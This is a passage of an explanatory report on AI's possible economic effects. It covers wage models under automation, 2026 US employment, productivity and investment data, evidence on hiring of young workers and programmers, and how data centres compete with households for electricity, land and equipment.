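Restrepo gives a more general version of the argument. Workers could in principle move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If they could earn more there, a competitive economy would already have arranged production that way, so total wages can't be lower than they were before AI. But he accepts that the argument fails if production depends on other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

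Hanson's model, in which wages fall below subsistence, implicitly contains such a shortage. Doubling the number of workers, computers and other equipment raises output by only about 71 per cent. Economists usually take diminishing returns of this kind as a sign that the model leaves out an input that nobody can increase, such as land.

Korinek and Suh explicitly include a resource in fixed supply in their model. When a tenth of all income goes to that resource, wages peak after about ten years even in their business-as-usual scenario. After 25 years labour has lost its scarcity value, although some tasks always remain for people. The fixed resource limits how much machinery is worth building, so investment eventually fails to keep pace with automation.

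Wages could still fall a long way without reaching subsistence, even if land isn't scarce. Restrepo compares a fully automated economy with one in which people did all the work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that the present economy is already partly automated, so the gain to workers is "much less assured". They cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. A drop to 36 per cent of today's wage, as in Korinek and Suh's model, would be a disaster for many people in rich countries even though they would remain above subsistence.

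### Conditions under which wages rise

Caselli and Manning prove that, under certain conditions, better technology raises the average real wage whatever form the technology takes. Their main conditions are that:

- doubling every input doubles output
- firms compete, so that lower costs lead to lower prices
- the interest rate stays the same
- machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods.

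Even without the last condition, at least one type of worker must gain. If people can move freely between occupations, all workers gain. This seems to describe the past reasonably well, when investment goods mostly became cheaper relative to consumer goods.

Digitopoly explains the core of the result with Simon's simpler version from 1965, in which the economy makes a single good that people can either consume or use as capital. Suppose one unit of the good takes half an hour of labour and 0.4 units of capital, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. With interest, the capital costs 0.44, which leaves 0.56 for half an hour's work, or 1.12 an hour. A new method needs a quarter of an hour of labour and 0.6 units of capital. The capital now costs 0.66, which leaves 0.34 for a quarter of an hour's work, or 1.36 an hour. Firms need half as much labour per unit, but the wage rises because labour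 is the only input whose supply can't grow.

The wage depends heavily on the interest rate. If the rush to buy machines drove the rate up to 25 per cent, the capital would cost 0.75 and the wage would drop to 1.00, less than before the invention. According to slides in the Bank of England's *The Labour Market Impact*, workers would then be suffering from too little investment, not too much. That is probably right, and it agrees with Korinek and Suh's finding that more machinery can lift wages again. But wages could still fall if AI spread faster than anyone could build the machinery to restore them.

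The result also depends on labour being the scarce input. Caselli and Manning say that if robots needed some rare earth, its owners might take the gains instead of workers. They also consider the case where robots are identical to people or better. Wages would then eventually fall to zero, but so would all prices, because nothing would limit production. This is the extreme case of the example with plentiful machines, and adding scarce land would have the same effect as before. Their theorem is therefore a good answer to the claim that automation must impoverish workers, but not to the concern that machines will compete with people for resources.

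Aghion, Jones and Jones give another reason for optimism in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. As machine-made goods become cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their income on them. Suppose a household spends $50 on manufactured goods and $50 on care that only people can provide. If the goods fall to a tenth of their price and the household buys twice as many, they cost $10, which leaves $90 for care. The number of carers can't grow as fast as the number of machines, so much of the extra money would go into higher wages.

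In this account, the tasks that only people can do are "weak links". They hold back everything else, so they command a high price. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Workers still receive about two-thirds of all income, even as the share of tasks left to them shrinks towards zero.

This result assumes that machines never take over the last tasks, that investment keeps up, and that no fixed resource limits growth. The average could also hide large differences between workers. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, they found that a shrinking minority could earn ever more while most people's wages collapsed.

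### Jobs that people might keep

Some work may remain human because customers want a person to do it. Thompson and colleagues point out that people watch athletes partly to see human effort, so a faster robot would not be a substitute. The Niskanen Center notes that yoga tapes have not replaced yoga instructors and seem to have increased demand for them. Hanson suggests that being served by a real person might also become a status symbol.

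Even a small amount of work that only humans can do could support wages in a rich economy. In one version of Hanson's model, some jobs remain exclusively human, so labour's share of output falls from 25 per cent to 5 per cent instead of to zero. Wages would at first be a fifth as high relative to output per person. But the economy would double every 27 months, so wages would return to their old level in about five and a half years and then keep rising.

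It is hard to tell how strong these preferences are. Restrepo asks whether people would still insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless artificial one as skilled as the world's best. Many probably would not, especially if the human cost much more. Preferences for live sport or a friend's cooking seem more likely to last, because the person is part of what people want.

The law can also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, whose jobs society might choose not to automate. They see two ways such choices could fail. If machines proved much fairer than human judges, it would become hard to justify letting humans decide people's fates. And if robots became indistinguishable from people, customers might not know which they were dealing with.

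Legal protection would also sacrifice more output over time. Korinek and Suh calculate what would happen if a government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their baseline AGI scenario, the government would start to intervene in year 14, and wages would keep rising instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would be giving up almost everything it could have produced. Voters might notice that countries that allowed full automation were becoming far richer.

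A third reason to employ people is that somebody has to answer for mistakes. An engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose a licence or go to prison, and it isn't clear what the equivalent punishment for a machine would be. But approving work takes much less labour than doing it, so one engineer might approve the designs of a thousand machines. That approval might also become a formality. Anthropic's staff already answer for AI agents although they see almost none of the individual steps the agents take.

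### Ford's argument about demand

Martin Ford, author of *Rise of the Robots* (2015), has argued that mass automation would undermine itself because workers are also customers. If machines took their jobs, they would buy less, companies would lose sales, and nobody would have a reason to pay for more machines. A reader commenting on Econlib (2010) similarly asked whether a small group of owners, who would soon have most of what they wanted, could buy enough to keep the economy going.

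The usual reply is that owners can invest as well as consume. Suppose an economy produces $100 worth of goods, of which workers buy $60, owners consume $20 and owners invest $20. If wages fall and workers can buy only $10 worth, all the goods are still sold as long as owners consume $30 and invest $60. The economy would then make fewer clothes and family cars, and more power stations and robot factories.

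This shows that an economy without mass consumption is possible, but not that the change would go smoothly. Companies usually build factories because they expect to sell what the factories make. If wages fell quickly and owners were unsure what to build instead, they might hold on to their money and cause a deep slump. Ford's argument is therefore much stronger as a warning about the transition than as a reason to think full automation can't happen.

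*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines whether owners can pay for continued automation without workers' savings. Part of the money for new machines comes from what workers save from their wages, so automation that cut wages too quickly could reduce its own funding. The paper defines "breakaway" as the point at which machine owners' savings are enough to maintain existing machines and keep automating.

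Automation can reach a point where owners' savings alone finance it, even while it lowers the economy's total income. Suppose, using invented numbers, that workers earn $60 a year and save 10%, while owners earn $40 and save 30%. Workers save $6 and owners save $12, so if automation requires $15 of investment a year, it still depends partly on workers' savings. Now suppose that more automation cuts workers' income to $40 and raises owners' income to $55. Total income falls from $100 to $95, but owners now save $16.50, which is enough to finance automation without workers' savings.

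The model assumes that savings pay for investment, so it doesn't settle Ford's worry that owners might not want to invest. Breakaway also doesn't determine total labour income, which depends on how quickly machines take over tasks, how much AI raises people's productivity in the tasks that remain, and how the stocks of machinery and AI grow. If the share of tasks left to people halves while AI makes people more than twice as productive at them, labour income can rise.

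Edhan and Hellman also show that people could keep many jobs long after machines can do most of the tasks involved. They assume that a job goes to a machine only when machines can do all of its core tasks. If each job has ten core tasks and tasks are automated in random order, people would still hold about 65 per cent of jobs when machines could do 90 per cent of tasks, but only about 10 per cent of jobs when machines could do 99 per cent. Employment could therefore stay fairly high until shortly before it collapsed.

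If the reply to Ford is right and owners' spending and savings can keep the economy going, companies have no commercial reason to preserve wages to sustain demand, which is bad for anyone who has only labour to sell.

### Living on capital instead of wages

People who own part of the machinery could prosper even if their labour became worthless. In Hanson's model, the average person's consumption can rise rapidly while wages collapse, if people keep a constant fraction of all capital. The economist Bryan Caplan restates this view in *What the Future Holds* (Bet On It), saying that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber people and earn only subsistence, while people would continue to live well above it.

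In the example with scarce land and energy, three meals a day cost about $600 a year. Someone with $12,000 invested at 5 per cent could buy them without working, as long as prices didn't rise further. Owning the scarce resources would also work. A person with enough land and energy for two meals an hour could sell those resources for $1 and earn another ten cents by cooking, exactly enough to buy two meals. This fits another of Restrepo's results: even when scarce resources push wages down, the total of wages and income from those resources still rises.

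Wages and income from property may go to different people, so a country's average income could multiply while everyone without property fell below subsistence. Restrepo suggests taxing the gains to fund a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. Either could work in principle, since there would be far more to share than today. But Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI companies might gain overwhelming political power along with their wealth, and they would have a reason to resist both policies.

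People could also buy shares in the machines, but most would have to pay for them out of wages, so they would need to buy them while their labour still had value. Edhan and Hellman find that investors who expect wages to shrink should start reducing their reliance on workers' savings early, while those savings are still useful to them. Households would have the opposite interest, since for many the years before wages fell would be the last chance to acquire an income that didn't depend on work.

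## What jobs and wages show so far

If machines were beginning to make human labour redundant, employment should be falling in the kinds of work that AI does well, and workers should be getting a smaller share of national income. Output per hour should be growing faster, and companies should be spending far more on machines. In the United States in 2026, companies are clearly spending far more on machines and the workers' share has fallen, but growth in output per hour looks fairly ordinary and the evidence on employment is mixed. Each of these changes can also have causes unrelated to AI.

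### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus worked out how to look for a singularity in economic data. People need physical goods such as food, and however cheap computation becomes, most production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth therefore depends on how easily information can replace those inputs. If the elasticity of substitution, which measures this, is above 1, computers and software make up a growing share of companies' costs. Growth then speeds up, because the fastest-improving input counts for more and more. If the elasticity is below 1, spending shifts towards whatever is still scarce, and better computers eventually make almost no difference to growth.

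In one of Nordhaus's simulations, information capital (such as computers and software) improves by 10 per cent a year, the number of workers stays the same and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, yet by year 80 their wages are rising by 200 per cent a year. Nordhaus therefore treats rapidly rising wages as a sign of the singularity, whereas wages can collapse in models where machines learn to do every task. Wages are a poor test because either a large rise or a large fall would fit one of these models.

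The table compares his results with Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of 12 indicators that includes some of his.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US data up to about 2013 | Stanford indicators, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | No, it shifted slightly away | Not included |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | No break from recent levels |
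| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by almost half a point a year from 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Capital goods become cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | No, the fall slowed after 2000 | Not included |
| Capital grows much faster than output | No, it grew slightly more slowly | Not included |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Yes, but slowly | Strong for software and research, mild for equipment |
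| Wages rise faster | No, they slowed after 2000 | Not included |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as economic growth above 20 per cent a year, which his simulation reached when capital's share of income passed 80 per cent. At the pace since 2000, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. He tentatively concluded that the singularity was not near, and kept that conclusion when he published the work in a journal in 2021. This was a reasonable reading of the data, but the date depends on the trends of those years continuing.

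The Stanford researchers fit a trend to each indicator up to 2019 and simulate how far it could have drifted by chance since then. They count a value in the top 5 per cent of simulations as strong evidence and one in the next 15 per cent as mild. In July, two indicators were strong, four mild and six neutral, and the team saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. Chance alone would put two or three of the 12 in the top 20 per cent, so six is more than expected, although many of the indicators move together. But the method measures change from the 2010 level, so trends that began long before modern AI can count as evidence, and both strong indicators are such trends.

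A neutral indicator comes closer to the idea of machines that build machines. It is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to the owners of capital, counted across the whole supply chain. If no workers were involved at any stage, that share would be 100%. It is flat or falling slightly.

### The American figures for 2026

US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier (The Straits Times, *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*, 2026). The rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, and many have stopped looking. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. Employers also cut 6,000 jobs in November.

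The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) attributes much of the weak job growth to retirements and the Trump administration's restrictions on immigration. Employers had 7.7 million jobs open in October, slightly more than one for every unemployed person, which is also evidence against mass redundancy. However, economists think that uncertainty, some of it about AI, is keeping companies from filling these jobs.

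**Productivity.** The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts output per hour in the second quarter of 2026 at 2.2 per cent above its level a year earlier. The bureau's figure was 2.1 per cent for the third quarter and 2.2 per cent for 2025 as a whole. In February, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown by 2.7 per cent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade, and took this as a sign that investment in AI was starting to pay off (Fortune, 2026). The official figure for 2025 is above that average by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 in his estimate.

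Productivity can grow this much without new technology. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives the example of companies that keep too many staff through a downturn and later cut the excess hours, which raises output per hour. Up to 2025, total labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than it had in 2013–19, while output grew at almost the same pace. Automation could explain that, but it should require more machines, and capital also grew more slowly.

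**Workers' share.** Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This is consistent with the claim that machines are making labour redundant, but in Nordhaus's data the workers' share was already falling from about 2000. The remainder also includes rents, depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed, so not all of it is income from machines. A smaller share also doesn't necessarily mean lower pay.

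Hourly wages rose by 3 per cent in the year to November while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so workers became slightly worse off. With unemployment this low, inflation is a more likely cause than competition from machines.

**Investment.** The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites forecasts of roughly double that for 2026, and warns that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The spending is good evidence of what executives expect machines to earn, but the executives could be wrong. For now, it also creates jobs. Factories added 13,000 jobs in November and construction firms added 8,000, which the Los Angeles Times links to the AI boom.

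### Layoffs and missing hires

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, and the total is less than 3 per cent of the jobs open in October.

The count depends on the reasons companies choose to give. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is cutting staff because of AI rather than because its sales are falling, so some of these layoffs probably had other causes. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Companies also don't announce decisions not to hire people, and AI may have had most of its effect so far by reducing hiring.

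Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for those missing hires in the records of the payroll company ADP. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, and sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent.

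Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample rose by about 6 per cent. The firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline is mostly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Where they mainly use it as an aid, employment is flat or rising. Base pay has hardly changed. One possible explanation for the difference by age is that AI can replace what people learn from textbooks more easily than what they learn on the job.

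Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Their own checks support that caution. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 points of their 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 only reversed that boom. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation also halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 points to 9. Something else, such as disrupted schooling, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may hurt them because it is good at what they studied, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect.

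The American Community Survey, a government survey of the whole population, shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, compared with 13.2 points less in the ADP data. The survey figure's margin of error includes zero. The results from the two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show gaps of more than 20 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite three other studies, including one from Yale's Budget Lab, as evidence that there has been no widespread decline in exposed jobs.

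Companies are probably hiring fewer beginners for some kinds of office work, and AI is a plausible cause. The size of the effect across the economy is much less certain. Comparing jobs more exposed to AI with less exposed ones would also miss any effect AI had on both.

### What executives report

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

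The American executives answered the survey in November 2025, so their answers can't reflect the more capable AI agents of 2026. An executive might also overlook a fall in hiring in one department, and a survey of existing firms will miss jobs that those firms later lose to new competitors with very few staff. Still, the executives' forecast is far from redundancy. If employment fell by 0.7 per cent every three years, it would take about 300 years to halve.

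### Much more code, slightly more software

Programmers use AI more heavily than most workers, and two studies from 2026 help explain why large changes in their work have had modest results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

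The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces. The order itself had little immediate effect. Output rose after each developer started using AI, and took about nine months to double. Longer hours may account for some of the increase, since developers were active for about one more day a month and the share of activity outside office hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. The researchers had no records of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell how many of the extra fixes repaired faults that AI had introduced.

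AI tools seem to increase coding activity more than the output of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare those who had adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain was 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents. But developers started only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, while total use of apps did not rise.

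Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, far below the value of 1 at which Nordhaus's prediction changes. Suppose AI and human effort start with equal weight in the standard formula. Multiplying AI effort by 2.8 then raises output by about 24 per cent, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 per cent. (The equal weights are an assumption for illustration.)

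That is strong evidence that AI still needs people to turn code into products, but the estimate would no longer apply if AI learned to choose what to build, review the code and decide when to release it. App use may also understate the benefit, because it leaves out software that companies write for themselves.

### Why steady employment does not settle the question

The redundancy claim concerns machines that can do every job at least as cheaply as people can. No such machines exist yet, so today's employment figures can't show what would happen if they did. Nordhaus recalls the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, the rare people who could add long columns of figures very quickly. Adding machines made their skill worthless, but they could do other work. National employment could be just as high now whether machines eventually take over only some tasks or all of them.

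An economic transformation can also begin very slowly. In another of Nordhaus's examples, computers become 10 per cent cheaper each year relative to other goods, and the elasticity is again 1.25. Their share of spending rises from 2 per cent to 2.6 per cent in ten years, almost exactly as it did in the United States after 2000, and overall growth rises only from 1.20 to 1.26 per cent a year. If this continued, the share would be about 7 per cent after 50 years and 20 per cent after 100. If prices fell five times as fast, it would reach 20 per cent in 20 years.

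Employment could lag even further behind, since people may keep a job until machines can do all of its core tasks, so steady employment is only weak evidence against eventual redundancy. But a forecast that fits every possible employment figure would be worthless, so people who predict redundancy need to identify a change that should come early. One reasonable candidate is the hiring gap spreading from people in their early twenties to more experienced workers. Up to June 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no persistent decline among experienced workers.

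## How machines could outbid people for energy and land

Machines could take resources away from people through ordinary markets, even if nobody wanted that to happen. The owner of a machine keeps buying electricity as long as the machine earns more than it costs to run. If many owners do this while the supply grows slowly, the price rises, and people who can't afford it have to use less. The same goes for land. This could happen even if wages didn't fall, but lower wages would make it worse because people would have less money to bid with.

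A machine's owner will pay at most what the machine earns from a kilowatt-hour, minus its other costs. According to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), electricity is typically a small share of a data centre's costs, most of which are for computing equipment. If the share is a tenth, doubling the electricity price raises total costs by only 10 per cent, and the owner will probably keep the machines running, since idle chips earn nothing. A family would also pay a lot to keep its fridge running, but it can do so only if it has money from elsewhere, because the fridge earns none.

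### A hectare of wheat or of solar panels

Data centres take up little land, but supplying their power takes much more, especially if it is solar. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

Suppose a farmer can either grow wheat on a hectare or rent it to a solar company that sells power to a data centre. A harvest of 3.5 tonnes at $200 a tonne brings in $700 a year, of which perhaps $200 is left after paying for seed, fertiliser and machinery. The same hectare could hold about half a megawatt of solar panels. In PJM, the grid that covers 13 US states, solar farms produced 21.4 per cent of their theoretical maximum in the first half of 2026 (Utility Dive, 2026). At that rate, the hectare would supply about 940 megawatt-hours a year.

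Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the average price of energy in PJM at $40 to $48 a megawatt-hour in each month from March to June, after a peak of $155 in January. If the data centre pays $50, the solar company's sales come to $47,000 a year. Suppose its equipment costs $500,000, or about $40,000 a year with interest and upkeep. That leaves $7,000 to pay for the land, 35 times the profit from wheat. (The wheat and equipment figures are round assumptions.)

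| Price per megawatt-hour | Yearly sales | Left after equipment | Who can pay more for the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $37,600 | −$2,400 | Wheat farmer |
| $50 | $47,000 | $7,000 | Solar company |
| $100 | $94,000 | $54,000 | Solar company |

Because equipment costs use up most of the company's revenue, a small change in the price of power greatly changes what it can pay for land. Doubling the price from $50 to $100 makes the bid nearly eight times as high, while a drop from $50 to $40 eliminates it.

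If enough farmers switched, wheat would become scarcer and more expensive. But the price would have to reach about $2,140 a tonne, nearly 11 times the assumed price, before a farmer could match a bid of $7,000. Solar farms are a long way from taking enough wheat land to cause that. Supplying all the world's data centres in 2030 from panels like these would take about a million hectares, less than half a per cent of the land now under wheat. Solar companies can also use deserts.

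### When machine work becomes cheap

The $100 row shows what happens if machine work becomes more valuable and data centres can pay more for power. If machine work instead became abundant and cheap, data centres might not be able to pay as much, depending on how efficiently machines use energy.

When better software reduces the energy a task uses, the machines' owner can bid more for electricity if the price of the task falls by a smaller percentage than its energy use. Suppose a task uses one kilowatt-hour and sells for $1, and the chips and other inputs cost 80 cents. The owner can pay up to 20 cents for the electricity. Better software then lets the same chips do ten tasks with one kilowatt-hour. If competition cuts the price of a task to 10 cents, the ten tasks still bring in $1 and the owner's maximum bid stays at 20 cents. If the price falls only to 20 cents, they bring in $2 and the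 maximum bid rises to $1.20. If it falls to 5 cents, they bring in 50 cents, which doesn't cover the chips and other inputs, so the owner stops buying electricity until chips become cheaper.

Efficiency gains in AI have so far not reduced its total demand for electricity. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If the tasks themselves had stayed the same, their number would have grown at least 15-fold. But people also moved to uses that need more energy, such as video and AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text answer.

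*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the economy before industrialisation, when land was scarce and was the most valuable input. The population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to survive. If owners could copy machines freely, they might similarly add more until the last one barely covered its running costs. Most of the gains would then go to whoever owned the energy and land.

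### What data centres do to electricity bills

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.7 per cent of world consumption, which was 28,600 terawatt-hours according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026). The agency expects their share to reach around 3 per cent in 2030. Data centres' consumption grew by 17 per cent in 2025, compared with 3 per cent for electricity as a whole, but they accounted for less than a tenth of the total increase.

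AI will also affect energy use elsewhere. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent by 2035, while well-documented uses of AI could save about 3 per cent if companies adopted them widely.

The competition is much stronger where data centres cluster. In 2025 the IEA estimated that a typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and that the largest then under construction would use 20 times as much. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, put data centres' share of US electricity at 5 per cent in 2024, with projections of 9 to 17 per cent by 2030. In Virginia the share is already above 20 per cent.

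Even current electricity use by American data centres is uncertain. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimates that servers used about 7 per cent of the commercial sector's electricity in 2025. That is only about half the amount implied by a 5 per cent share of all electricity, a large gap even though servers are only part of a data centre. The EIA launched voluntary pilot surveys of data centres in March 2026, which should eventually reduce the uncertainty.

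PJM provides the clearest evidence that data centres can raise other people's costs. Its customers pay for both electricity and capacity, which is a power station's commitment to be available when the grid needs it. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, shows that the auction price of capacity jumped from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $270 for the following year, and has been between $325 and $334 since. A price cap kept it from going higher.

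Monitoring Analytics, which independently monitors PJM's markets, attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in July's auction to data centres. It attributes $29.4 billion to them over the last four auctions, or 46 per cent of the total. Customers won't pay all of this, because some buyers have their own power stations or fixed their prices in separate contracts (PJM, 2026).

Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for data centres that companies had not yet built. Households can therefore start paying for data centres' electricity supply before those data centres are running.

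Monitoring Analytics calculates that data centres added $11.11 to the wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, bringing it to $114.50. A household that uses 800 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 more if the full increase reached its bill. The estimate covers only capacity costs, not any effect on energy prices or transmission costs. Average bills in New Jersey had already risen by 17 to 20 per cent in 2025, partly because of capacity prices.

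High prices in PJM haven't yet had their expected effect of encouraging companies to build power stations until prices fall again. In its two most recent auctions, PJM bought 5.6 per cent less capacity than its reserve targets required. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permits, scarce equipment, doubts about how much of the forecast demand will appear, and a price that is guaranteed for only one year. PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* (2026) gives a similar explanation.

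### How a large user can lower the price

A large new customer can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to maintain and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay a grid charge of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the grid has spare capacity, the charge falls to 8 cents. If the grid instead needs new equipment costing $50 million a year, the charge rises to 12 cents.

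Watten and colleagues at the research institute EPRI found that the first effect was stronger in the United States between 2015 and 2024. Companies may have chosen to build data centres in states where electricity was already cheap, so the researchers compared states by the length of interstate highway in a 1947 national plan. Fibre-optic cables later followed the highways and attracted data centres. The researchers adjusted for the plan's effects on population and economic activity, and it should have little other effect on today's electricity prices.

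They estimate that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered household prices by about 3.5 per cent, and that growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered average prices by roughly 6 per cent. The method assumes that old highway plans are linked to electricity prices only through data centres, which is hard to check with only about 50 states. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) also cites a working paper that found a small average price increase across some US counties after their first data centre arrived.

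The EPRI result is consistent with the PJM figures because it covers a period that ended before the very high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that larger AI data centres could reverse the benefit if the grid can't expand cheaply. Data centres probably lowered bills while there was spare capacity and began to raise them in places where it ran out.

Texas shows that growth in data centres doesn't have to cause a power shortage. In March 2026, traders there were buying power for delivery up to 2030 at roughly flat prices. The IEA says one likely reason is that companies are quickly adding solar, wind and batteries, although traders may also doubt that all the planned data centres will open.

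Much of the problem is confined to a few hours a year. The IEA calculates that if data centres could cut their use of the grid for about 9 to 88 hours a year (0.1 to 1 per cent of the time), existing electricity systems would have room for all the new data centres it expects by 2035. On-site batteries could cover many of those hours. Operators are less willing to pause computing, because the chips cost much more than the electricity.

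### Turbines, memory chips and local opposition

People also compete with data centres for equipment. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025, and Lahvis and colleagues report that high demand for equipment has made new gas power stations significantly more expensive. A town that wants a new power station may therefore have to outbid a technology company for the turbine. The IEA also expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027.

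Residents can sometimes stop a data centre project even when its owner could easily outbid them. Roughly 70 per cent of Americans say they would oppose a data centre near them, and their concerns include noise, air pollution, water use and electricity bills. The IEA lists community opposition among the difficulties developers now face, and expects that some proposed projects will never go ahead. A refusal protects local residents, but the developer can often build elsewhere.

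### How much energy the Earth can supply

The Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, while people use roughly 20 terawatts of energy from all sources. Data centres use an average of about 0.055 terawatts of electricity. The shortages of 2026 are therefore shortages of power stations, grid connections and equipment. Energy itself could become scarce later, because using it produces heat and collecting it takes land.

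The Earth absorbs about 70 per cent of the sunlight it receives, or 122,000 terawatts, and has to radiate the same amount back into space. If machines added 1 per cent to this heat by using nuclear or fossil energy, they would be using about 60 times as much energy as people use now. The Earth would then have to radiate 1 per cent more heat. Because radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, the Earth's absolute temperature would need to rise by about a quarter of one per cent, or around 0.6 degrees. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour could make the rise considerably larger. If energy use doubled every year, as in some forecasts of an industrial explosion, it would reach this level in six years. At 3 per cent growth a year, it would take about 140 years.

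Solar panels would avoid most of the extra heat but would need far more land. With the panels in the hectare example, covering 1 per cent of the world's land would produce about 16 terawatts. Supplying 60 times today's energy use would mean covering three-quarters of the world's land. More closely packed and more efficient panels would need less land, and some could float at sea. An economy on that scale would still compete with farms and forests for land almost everywhere.

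### Would machines leave the Earth alone?

Energy is much more plentiful in space. The Sun radiates about 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Some people conclude that very capable machines would go to space for resources and have no reason to bother with the Earth.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, calculates that if machines surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would reduce their energy by about 0.000000045 per cent. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give any particular stranger $77, but that gives him no reason to do it. Similarly, the machines would leave the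 gap only if they, or their owners, wanted the Earth to have sunlight.

Yudkowsky also doesn't expect people to be able to buy the sunlight. A comparative advantage doesn't mean people could produce enough with $77 worth of sunlight to outbid machines that could use it themselves. The cook in the earlier wage example had a comparative advantage too, but earned too little to buy a meal.

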